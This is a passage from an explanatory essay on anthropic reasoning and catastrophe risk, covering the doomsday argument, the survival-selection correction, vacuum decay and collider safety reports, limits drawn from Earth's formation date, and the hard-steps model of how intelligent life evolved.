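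Thomas rejects the doomsday argument for another reason, developed in his earlier paper *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021). He thinks that people who know who they are should normally set their probability for an event equal to its known chance, even if the event affects how many people ever live. Suppose a fair coin determines whether 10 people ever live (heads) or 100 (tails). Person number 7 should then give heads a probability of one half. SIA gives her the same answer, but Thomas doesn't assume SIA. He leaves open what someone who had no idea who she was should believe, and thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on such a strange situation. He expects this to be one of the more controversial parts of his case.

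Not everyone accepts that the doomsday argument fails. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend a rule called full indexical conditioning. Under this rule, an observer should judge each hypothesis by the joint probability it gives that someone with exactly her memories exists and that a random draw from all observers would pick her. In the doomsday argument, the chance that someone with her birth number and memories exists is the same for any total number of observers, N, large enough to include her. The chance of drawing her is 1/N, so larger totals lose probability, though Brewer and colleagues regard the effect as modest.

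The statistician Radford Neal proposed using only the existence of someone with Alice's memories, without the random draw. In the eruption example, this gives 72 to 1, the same as SIA. Brewer and colleagues object that his approach makes life seem common on far too little evidence. With priors that spread probability evenly across powers of ten, Alice's existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets.

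Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of group doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. Alice's share of a large group equals her share of a smaller group within it multiplied by that group's share of the whole. In the eruption example, people with one eruption in their record are a share of those in the 11th period, who are a share of everyone who ever lives. Both shares depend on the eruption rate, and a group limited to the 11th period leaves out the second. When the group includes everyone, Brewer and colleagues' rule favours the lower rate by 47 to 1 for one planet and 8 to 1 for very many, as the last row of the table shows. The odds depend on whether the group includes future people, but they favour the lower rate either way. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument should be less confident that the rate is low, but still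 has no reason to correct the record as the anthropic shadow would require.

### A test with bets

If the correction is right, people should do well when they act on it. Suppose the first inhabitants of a planet leave money and instructions for descendants in the 11th period. The inhabitants think eruption rates of 1/2 and 1/11 are equally likely. Their descendants can take a bet that wins $1 if the rate is 1/2 and loses $3 if it is 1/11. If the descendants find one eruption in their record and apply the correction, they will favour 1/2 by about 4 to 1, expect to gain about 19 cents, and take the bet.

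The founders have no reason to want their descendants to apply the correction. If there were a million planets with each eruption rate, descendants who find one eruption would win a total of $537 on the dangerous planets and lose about $116,000 on the safer ones. The founders make this calculation before any eruptions have happened, so no selection effect can distort it. Even founders who believe in the correction, and expect to keep believing in it, would do better by their own standards to forbid their descendants to use it.

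However, the result depends on how the founders measure success. Suppose there are very many planets, all with the same unknown rate, and the founders care only about the average gain among people alive in the 11th period. If the rate is 1/2, 39% of those people take the bet and win $1, an average gain of 39 cents. If the rate is 1/11, 10% take it and lose $3, an average loss of 30 cents. With both rates equally likely, the founders would now approve the bet.

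Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory deals with this kind of disagreement by replacing the question of what people should believe about their place in the world with the question of which policy they should follow, given that others in the same position will make the same choice. People who want to maximise total welfare act as if they accepted SIA, while those who want to maximise average welfare act as if they accepted SSA. So betting can't prove that the correction is wrong for someone who cares only about the average among survivors.

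But that is a strange goal for anyone worried about extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone on most planets would not count as a loss, because the average includes only survivors. People who want to keep their planet alive have to count the planets that die too, and they should then estimate the danger from the record without correcting for having survived.

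## What relativity prevents us from seeing

Relativity makes almost no difference to the length of any record of survival. Moving clocks run slow, and Earth moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow from the early universe that cosmologists use to define rest. A clock moving at speed v loses about v²/2c² of the time that passes, where c is the speed of light. At Earth's present speed, it loses about 3,400 years in 4.5 billion, or eight weeks in the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. The uncertainty in the age of a single old fossil is usually far larger.

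Relativity limits the evidence that can have reached us. This hardly matters for most hazards, because astronomers can track asteroids and count stellar explosions in other galaxies. But vacuum decay would travel at almost the speed of light without weakening, so nobody could observe it from a safe distance.

### How the vacuum could decay

Empty space contains fields, such as the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass. These fields have energy, and their present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. Decay to a lower state would happen in steps:

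1. The vacuum starts out metastable, which means that small disturbances can't move it to the lower state. Water can behave in a similar way, staying liquid below its freezing point until a large enough ice crystal forms.
2. Quantum mechanics gives the fields in a tiny region a very small chance of "tunnelling" through the energy barrier to the lower state. This creates a bubble of the new vacuum.
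3. A bubble of radius r releases energy (4/3)πr³ε, where ε is the energy difference per unit volume. Its wall costs energy 4πr²σ, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area. The gain exceeds the cost only if r is greater than 3σ/ε.
4. In a bubble that large, the released energy drives the wall outwards until it is moving at almost the speed of light.
5. Inside the bubble, particles have different properties, so matter as we know it can't exist.

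Hut and Rees add in *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983) that if the new vacuum contained any particles, singularities would quickly develop inside the bubble.

### Warning times

Suppose a destructive front starts at distance d and travels at speed v. Its light takes d/c to reach Earth and the front itself takes d/v, so the warning time is:

d(1/v − 1/c)

The table gives warning times for two distances, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The last column gives the share of fronts starting in our past light cone that would still be on their way, and therefore visible to people still alive. If fronts start at random places and times, this share is 1 − (v/c)³.

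| Speed of front | Warning from 1,000 light-years | Warning from 1 billion light-years | Share still on their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1,000 years | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 0.9c | 111 years | 111 million years | 27% |
| 0.99c | 10 years | 10 million years | 3% |
| 0.999999c | 9 hours | 1,000 years | 0.0003% |
| c | None | None | 0% |

If fronts moved at half the speed of light, there would be about seven on their way for every one that had already arrived. According to *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, astronomers would see dark spheres where a spreading chain reaction had destroyed the stars. The absence of such spheres is evidence against slow fronts, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone having survived one. If fronts moved at the speed of light, astronomers would see no spheres, however common the fronts were.

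### Whether it has already happened somewhere

Whether the vacuum has already decayed in a particular distant place can depend on the observer. Two observers who pass each other at speed v disagree by vd/c² about what is happening "now" at distance d along their line of motion. At 370 kilometres per second and a billion light-years, the disagreement is about 1.2 million years. At walking pace, it is still more than four years. When two observers pass each other on Earth, the formation of a bubble a billion light-years away could therefore be in the past for one and in the future for the other.

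Cosmic time gives a conventional answer to whether a distant event has already happened, but the choice of convention doesn't affect what can happen on Earth. Only events in Earth's past light cone can have affected Earth so far, and all observers agree on which events those are. If bubbles spread at the speed of light, Earth's survival means that none has formed in that region, but we can't infer from it whether any have formed elsewhere. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a bubble that formed today more than roughly 17 billion light-years away would never reach Earth.

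This also means the constant-rate model used for species doesn't fit vacuum decay. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* credits Jordi Miralda-Escudé with the point that the past light cone's volume in space and time grew as the fourth power of the universe's age while matter or radiation dominated the expansion. If bubbles formed at a constant rate per unit volume, the danger to any one place would have increased over time.

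### The argument from cosmic rays

Hut and Rees wanted to know whether a particle accelerator could set off vacuum decay. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been hitting Earth's atmosphere for billions of years. But Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that these collisions reach only about a million GeV (a GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass). A future accelerator might exceed that and create conditions that had never occurred naturally on Earth.

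Hut and Rees therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. They calculated that about 100,000 such collisions, at energies of 100 billion GeV or more, had taken place in our past light cone. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was designed to reach 14,000 GeV. They reasoned that if collisions like these could trigger vacuum decay, it should have happened already.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated the argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, which collides gold nuclei. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei had happened in our past light cone, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC. Dividing the second number by the first gave a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger decay. Gold is much rarer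 than iron in cosmic rays, and allowing for this weakened the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Ćirković and colleagues criticised this accelerator argument because any observer, in any universe, will find that no collision in their past light cone has destroyed the vacuum. Thomas would reply that survival is still evidence, though correcting for survival is easiest to defend in the case of vacuum decay.

Part of the argument does not depend on this dispute. Cosmic rays produce far more collisions than RHIC does, so RHIC adds very little to whatever danger exists naturally, however dangerous each collision is. An upper limit on the natural danger would therefore also put a limit on the danger from accelerators. Tegmark and Bostrom try to derive the natural limit from the date of Earth's formation.

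Theory offers another way to assess the risk without relying on our past survival. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that setting off a decay would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the Higgs field, all overlapping in one place. A violent collision is about as unlikely to produce this arrangement as the vacuum is to decay on its own. If he is right, high-energy collisions are safe.

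### Strangelets and small black holes

Two other suggested accelerator disasters would spread more slowly, so they would leave evidence for people elsewhere. In one, a collision creates a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary atoms. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, which physicists think very unlikely, one might absorb nuclei until it had consumed the planet. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes the remains of Earth as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

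The other disaster involves a microscopic black hole that sinks into Earth and grows. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly by emitting Hawking radiation, but nobody has directly observed this process.

Both dangers should also threaten other bodies that cosmic rays hit. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars and know of many stars more than 10 billion years old. If one of those distant objects had been destroyed, people on Earth would have survived to notice.

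The Moon's survival is less independent of our own than it seems. Jaffe and colleagues base their case for safety mainly on theory, but they also call the Moon's survival powerful evidence, because about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on its surface without turning it into strange matter. However, Dar and colleagues expect that a planet's conversion could end in a supernova-like explosion. If the Moon had exploded that way, it would have killed everyone on Earth, so the selection objection applies here too.

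There is also a physical difference between cosmic rays and colliders. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates keeps moving at almost the speed of light and would probably break apart in further collisions. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore used a different set of natural collisions:

1. Some cosmic rays meet almost head-on in space, so any strangelets they made would be slow enough to survive.
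2. Over billions of years, these strangelets would collect in the gas from which stars form.
3. A strangelet inside a star would convert it to strange matter and release at least as much energy as a supernova.
4. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits how many stars can be dying in this way.

The result was a limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running RHIC. The evidence comes from stars whose destruction would not have harmed anyone here, so it avoids the selection objection. But Jaffe and colleagues describe a remaining gap, which is that a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory yet decay before reaching a star.

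For black holes, the best evidence comes from dead stars. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, suppose that Hawking radiation does not exist. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then stop inside Earth or the Sun, which have evidently come to no harm. Neutral ones would pass straight through, so Giddings and Mangano turn to white dwarfs and neutron stars, dead stars dense enough to stop them.

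The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. If gravity returns to normal within about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume Earth than the Sun will last. If the extra strength extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars known to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies in every case. Neutron stars have strong magnetic fields that could keep the most energetic cosmic rays away, but Giddings and Mangano find that the rays could make black holes by hitting a companion star instead.

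CERN's own safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relies on this work. It estimates that cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, a billion on the Sun and about 10³¹ across the visible universe. The report can cite the survival of distant stars as evidence about black holes, but for vacuum decay it says only that the universe still exists. It doesn't address the selection objection, which Tegmark and Bostrom had published three years earlier.

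### How safe is safe enough?

Even limits that avoid the selection objection may not be low enough. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplied the RHIC risk limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths. Dar and colleagues' limit for ten years of running, 2 × 10⁻⁸, corresponds to up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit from Jaffe and colleagues, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to up to 60,000. Kent thought nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

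He called these figures limits, since the true risk could well be zero. But he showed that physicists had misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although their limit allows a high chance of destroying Earth over that period. Jaffe's team had said that some of its weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the team withdrew that description and tightened the limits tenfold.

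Kent compared the limits with British guidance on nuclear waste, which sets a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, that limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would make it about ten million times stricter.

An earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, raises a more basic difficulty. Scientists often ignore an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, but a 1% chance of error is alarming when the subject is the end of the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

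P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

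Their main example of such a flaw is overlooking the selection effect, an omission that went unnoticed for five years while RHIC ran. If Thomas is right, this was not a flaw, and the correction was the mistake. Either way, capable people got an argument about the end of the world wrong, so the example still supports their general point. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, uses the errors in the RHIC papers as a reason to suspect undiscovered errors in Giddings and Mangano.

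P(X given not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, is hard to estimate. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make a collider dangerous, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to use. Several independent arguments help more than one very precise argument, because all of them would have to fail. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering several. Black holes made in a collider should evaporate. If they don't, they should stay charged and stop inside ordinary bodies. If they are neutral instead, their effects should be visible in dense stars.

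### Calculating the lifetime of the vacuum

Physicists can also estimate the danger of vacuum decay from measured properties of particles, without using our survival as evidence. They start from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Given current measurements, it implies that the Higgs field has a lower-energy state at very high field values, above about 10¹⁰ GeV, and that the present vacuum is therefore metastable.

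Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculated how often bubbles should form, correcting earlier work that had counted some of the possible field fluctuations too many times. The correction raised the calculated rate by a factor of about a million, but it is still only about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ bubbles per billion years in a cube 3.3 billion light-years across. Our past light cone contains roughly 200 times that volume of space and time, so the chance that a bubble has formed anywhere in it is around 10⁻⁸⁶⁹.

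Raising or lowering the strength of the strong nuclear force by one standard error changes the exponent by 200 to 330, and the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, matters almost as much. Even if both of these and the Higgs mass were off by one standard error in the direction that raises the rate, the rate would be no higher than about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

The vacuum may be completely stable rather than metastable. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports that it would be stable if the top quark's mass were below about 171.5 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.4 GeV. Baratella and colleagues used 172.6 GeV, only 0.6% higher. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) likewise finds that present measurements can't rule out stability.

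The result also depends on how exact the calculation is. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) compares versions that include different numbers of corrections, and the crudest wrongly predicts that the vacuum would have decayed long ago. Baratella and colleagues used a much more exact version.

The largest uncertainty is whether the Standard Model holds at the energies involved, about 10¹⁷ GeV, or some ten trillion times the energy of the LHC. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of 20 experts, 14 said roughly that the Standard Model predicts metastability but is probably wrong or incomplete at such energies. By Ord and colleagues' formula, almost all of the probability of vacuum decay therefore comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, so no one should use 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ as the probability of decay.

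Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum more or less stable. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) considers heavy particles that could shorten the vacuum's lifetime to less than the present age of the universe, and uses the vacuum's survival to limit what else such a theory must contain. This is a normal way to test physics, but it again relies on survival as evidence. Someone who accepts the selection objection therefore can't use a theory that passed this test as independent proof of safety.

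There is still some reason for reassurance, because a vacuum lifetime close to the universe's present age would be a remarkable coincidence. Small changes in the inputs move the decay rate by hundreds of powers of ten, while only about ten powers of ten separate a rate that would have destroyed the vacuum within a billion years from one that would let it outlast the last stars. Much faster decay would leave almost no observers anywhere, and much slower decay would be harmless. This reasoning fails if some unknown process favours a particular lifetime, which *Spontaneous symmetry breaking, gauge hierarchy and electroweak vacuum metastability* (2024) considers plausible.

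## What the dates of Earth and of intelligent life add

People who refuse to count their own survival as evidence of safety can still learn about danger from dates. Suppose trains on a long railway line often break down for good, and a researcher at the terminus can interview only the passengers who arrive. All of them have had a safe journey, however bad the trains are. But if breakdowns are common, most of them will have boarded close to the terminus, because few trains get through from farther away. Meeting a passenger who has travelled the whole line is therefore evidence that breakdowns are rare.

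### Earth's date in cosmic time

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom apply this reasoning to vacuum decay, which would spread at almost the speed of light and leave nothing behind it. A destroyed region of space can't form planets, so a planet that forms late needs a region that has already lasted a long time. Let τ be the average time before a catastrophe reaches a given place. The chance that the place lasts until time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ), and the calculation runs as follows:

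1. Start with the dates at which habitable planets form. Tegmark and Bostrom took these from a model of the Milky Way that Charles Lineweaver and two colleagues published in 2004.
2. Multiply the number of planets formed at each date by e^(−t/τ), the chance that their region has lasted that long.
3. Rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the formation dates that observers should expect to find.
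4. Add up the share of observers whose planets formed at least 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, as Earth did. If a value of τ makes that share tiny, the value is probably wrong.

For example, suppose equal numbers of habitable planets formed 5, 7 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang. With no catastrophes, a third of observers would live on the youngest planets. That share would fall to 27% if τ were 10 billion years, and to less than 2% if τ were 1 billion years.

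Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but the calculation doesn't need that number. If a planet forms at time p and its observers take a further time s to appear, its region has to last for p + s. The chance of that is e^(−(p + s)/τ) = e^(−p/τ) × e^(−s/τ). The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels when the results are rescaled. This works only if evolution is equally fast on both groups of planets. If early planets were short of some element that life needs, for instance, their observers might take longer to appear.

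With Lineweaver's dates, a τ of 2.5 billion years gives a 5% chance of a planet forming as late as Earth did. The chance falls to 1% if τ is 1.6 billion years and to 0.1% if it is 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom treat these values as lower limits on τ at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. They think errors in the planet-formation model could change the results by about 20%.

The 95% limit is weaker than it sounds, because Earth would be a fairly late planet even if no catastrophe ever happened. In 2015 the astronomers Peter Behroozi and Molly Peeples estimated that Earth formed after about 80% of the Earth-like planets that exist today. That is close to the 75% in Lineweaver's model, so the newer estimate probably wouldn't change the limits much. But it gives a date as late as Earth's only about a 20% chance even without catastrophes. A τ of 2.5 billion years makes such a date about four times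 less likely, while a τ of 1.1 billion years makes it about 200 times less likely, so the evidence against the shorter τ is much stronger.

### The same limit from plain survival

Thomas thinks this detour through formation dates is unnecessary. The full evidence is that no decay had reached this place by 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang, that Earth formed at about 9.1 billion years, and that observers took about another 4.5 billion to appear. As in his recalculation for human extinction, the probabilities of the dates of formation and evolution cancel, which leaves only the chance of surviving, e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives the other two figures in the last column:

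| Chance of the evidence at the limit | Limit on τ from Earth's formation date | Limit on τ from plain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 1% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 0.1% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

So even for vacuum decay, where correcting for survival is easiest to defend, the choice between the two methods changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

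The assumption of a constant danger matters more. If the danger grows with the volume of the past light cone, the chance of lasting until time t is e^(−(t/τ)⁴), which falls much more steeply at late dates. Tegmark and Bostrom say this sharpens their constraint, but they give no figure. However, (p + s)⁴ doesn't split into a part for the planet and a part for its observers, so the time that observers take to evolve no longer drops out of the calculation.

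A stricter limit on τ can also allow a higher risk today. Applied to plain survival at the 5% level, the fourth-power formula gives a τ of at least 10.4 billion years, more than twice Thomas's figure. But in this version the danger rises with time, so at that limit the chance of decay today would be about 1 in 1.1 billion a year, four times what Thomas's limit allows. The true difference is probably smaller, because the volume of the past light cone grows more slowly once dark energy dominates the expansion. Either way, one in a billion a year is a reasonable round figure for the highest chance of decay that the dates permit.

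Tegmark and Bostrom use that figure to set an upper limit on the danger from particle accelerators. They rely on the Brookhaven safety report by Jaffe and colleagues, which suggests that natural processes would set off any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives a limit of 10⁻¹² a year, which is 1,000 times the 10⁻¹⁵ that Kent derived from British guidance on nuclear waste. For vacuum decay, however, the report's counts of cosmic-ray collisions imply a factor of more than 10²⁵ instead of 1,000. If those counts are right, the danger from vacuum decay is far below Kent's figure.

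These limits cover only catastrophes that people don't cause and that permanently sterilise a planet or region. An asteroid that killed all humans but spared bacteria would not count. The argument from Earth's formation date also doesn't cover events that strike single planets, since a planet can't be hit before it exists. Evidence about those events has to come from other planets and stars, or from Earth's own history.

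### Carter's coincidence

Intelligent life also appeared late in Earth's habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. Humans therefore appeared about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of about 5.5 billion.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew attention to this kind of coincidence in 1983. Nuclear reactions determine how long the Sun lasts, while mutation and natural selection determine how fast life evolves, so the two timescales have no obvious reason to be similar. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out the three possibilities that Carter considered:

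- Intelligent life usually evolves much faster than stars age. In that case, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- Intelligent life usually takes about as long as a star lasts. This would be a remarkable coincidence between unrelated processes.
- Intelligent life usually takes far longer than a star lasts. Most planets then never have observers, but any observers who do exist must have appeared before their time ran out, and they will probably have appeared late.

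Carter chose the last of these. He concluded that creatures like us are rare, even on planets like Earth.

### The hard-steps model

Carter explained the rarity by supposing that evolution has to pass through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. Possible examples are the origin of life and the first cells with nuclei. The model makes definite predictions about timing:

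1. Let T be the length of the habitable period. A hard step has a small and nearly constant chance of happening in any million years, so its chance of having happened by time t is proportional to t.
2. The chance that n hard steps have all happened in order by time t is proportional to tⁿ.
3. Among the few planets where all n steps happen within the period, the share that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ.
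4. On those planets, the last step comes on average at T × n/(n + 1), and the steps before it are evenly spaced, T/(n + 1) apart.

The probabilities of the steps cancel out, because observers see only the planets where each step happened in time. A step that would take 100 billion years on average therefore gives the same timetable as one that would take 100 trillion.

Setting n/(n + 1) equal to 4.5/5.5 gives n = 4.5, or about four or five hard steps. In 1983 Carter thought there were only one or two, because he expected Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years in all. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) uses a habitable period of about 6 billion years and gets between four and eight steps. He prefers five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars.

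We can't determine the number of hard steps from our arrival time alone. With only one hard step, observers would have an 18% chance of arriving at least as late as we did, and with 12 they would have a 9% chance of arriving this early. The spacing between steps provides a further check. Mills and colleagues list the five candidates that researchers propose most often: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. On average these came 0.84 billion years apart, which is close to the spacing of about 0.92 billion years expected for five hard steps in 5.5 billion years. However, researchers already knew the rough dates when they chose the candidates.

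### How hard the steps might be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) choose up to four steps and use their dates to infer how hard each one was, whereas Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. The four steps are the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, another co-author, also worked on the 2019 study of natural extinction rates.

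Their prior for the average time a step takes is log-uniform, from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10¹⁹ years. They then calculate how probable the actual dates are under each combination of rates, counting only histories in which all the steps finish before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Very fast rates fit the dates badly, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. Once rates are moderately slow, making them even slower barely changes the fit.

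The prior gives an 18% probability to rates at which all four steps have better than a 1% chance of finishing in time. Taking the dates into account lowers that probability to 0.03%. But the dates show only that the steps were not fast. Estimates of how slow they were depend almost entirely on the prior, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that any upper end for the prior will be controversial.

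The result also depends on the disputed correction for survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count only the histories in which intelligent life evolves, so they treat its existence on Earth as no evidence that it evolves easily. Without that correction, their model would imply that all the steps almost certainly happen within 100 billion years. SIA has a similar effect, because it favours hypotheses on which more planets have observers. Someone who rejects the correction for catastrophes, as Thomas does, therefore needs a reason to accept it for evolution.

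### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had found it difficult to think of anything that would delay intelligent life if it usually evolved quickly. Mills's team replies that Earth could have caused the delay. For most of its history, the atmosphere had too little oxygen for humans. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently. Open fires need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history to date had passed.

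The hard-steps model also assumes that a step that happened only once was probably unlikely. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for why a step appears to have happened only once. The organisms that took it may have filled the available living space and prevented anything similar from evolving again. Or the step may have happened several times, and all but one of the resulting groups died out without leaving a recognisable trace.

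An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily that could happen. The ancestors of plants and algae captured photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella*'s ancestors did the same independently about 100 million years ago, but biologists know of only three photosynthetic species in the group. If those had died out long ago, biologists probably wouldn't know about the second capture.

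Carter defends the hard-steps model by pointing out that living things produced Earth's oxygen, so its late rise may itself be the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues answer that, in some models, oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. They accept that a version of the hard-steps model would remain viable if the rise was not inevitable.

To test the effect of oxygen, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve before oxygen was plentiful, and that intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates. This made fast rates look much more likely, since both steps then happened fairly soon after they became possible. But more than 60% of the posterior probability still went to rates that would produce intelligent life on fewer than one planet in a trillion. Much of that probability comes from the very wide prior, so the result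 is weak evidence against the view that such slow rates are implausible.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Future observations could help decide between the two views. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding a second, independent origin of life would be strong evidence that life starts easily.

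### Four billion years of unbroken life

This dispute affects what Earth's long history can show about catastrophes that would end all life here but be hard to see from a distance, such as a permanent freeze or runaway heating. Someone who doesn't correct for survival can ignore the dispute. For them, 4.5 billion years without such a catastrophe limits the rate to at most one every 1.5 billion years (at a relative likelihood of 0.05), whatever caused intelligent life to arrive late.

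For someone who does correct, the cause of the delay matters a great deal. The table applies the methods used earlier for humanity's 200,000 years to the whole history of the planet:

| Why intelligent life came late | Limit without correction | Limit with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Five hard steps | One per 1.5 billion years | One per 400 million years |
| Too little oxygen until 400 million years ago | One per 1.5 billion years | One per 130 million years |

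If intelligent life depends on hard steps, a few planets get through them early by luck, so a long history is still some evidence of safety. If oxygen always takes about 4 billion years to build up, no observers can appear before then, and only the time since counts as evidence. But Mills and colleagues think oxygen could build up faster or slower on planets that start out different from Earth.

Even the weakest limit in the table puts the chance that natural causes will sterilise Earth in the next century at less than one in a million. Estimates of the natural extinction risk for humans are far higher, so most of that risk must come from events that life as a whole would survive.

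Toby Tyrrell's climate simulations, published in 2020, suggest that luck may have helped to keep Earth habitable. He created 100,000 imaginary planets with randomly chosen climate feedbacks, which could steady the temperature or drive it away from its starting point. He simulated each planet 100 times, with different random shocks, to see whether it stayed habitable for 3 billion years. About 9% of the planets stayed habitable in at least one run, but only one did so in all 100.

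So a planet can stay habitable for a long time even if it was never certain to. But planets with stabilising feedbacks do so more often, so they will be over-represented among those that last. Earth's past is therefore evidence that its climate is fairly stable, but also that it may have been lucky. The simulations can't be used to estimate how much stability and luck each contributed, because their random feedbacks are not estimates of how real planets behave.

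### Catastrophes that set life back

A catastrophe could also undo a step without ending life. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds such setbacks to the hard-steps model. In one version there are six hard steps, and any catastrophe before the third step sends life back to the beginning. If catastrophes are frequent, the planets that produce observers are mostly ones where the first three steps happened in quick succession, before a catastrophe could interrupt them.

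Because the early steps happened fast, observers on such a planet could easily think they were likely, when they were very unlikely and the danger was high. If complex life is more fragile than simple life, later steps should come closer and closer together. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that this might explain why so much complexity has appeared in the last 500 million years.

Earth's history fits poorly with the idea that catastrophes alone, rather than hard steps, delayed intelligent life. On this view, events such as gamma-ray bursts kept setting life back until they became rarer across the galaxy. But gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, and cells with nuclei still took well over a billion years to appear in the sea. Complex animals took about another billion.

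Repeated setbacks should also have left fossils. If catastrophes had been the main obstacle, the fossil record might show that vertebrates had repeatedly colonised the land and been wiped out. Instead, vertebrates first came ashore about 340 million years ago and have lived on land ever since. Partial catastrophes leave survivors, so the selection objection applies less to this evidence than to the absence of a sterilising catastrophe.

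### The silent sky and our early date

Hard steps also affect what we can infer from seeing no sign of other civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread across the galaxy. If evolution has several hard steps, most of the filter is behind us, and the lack of visible civilisations is no reason to fear for the future. If intelligent life evolves easily, civilisations may be common but tend to destroy themselves before they spread.

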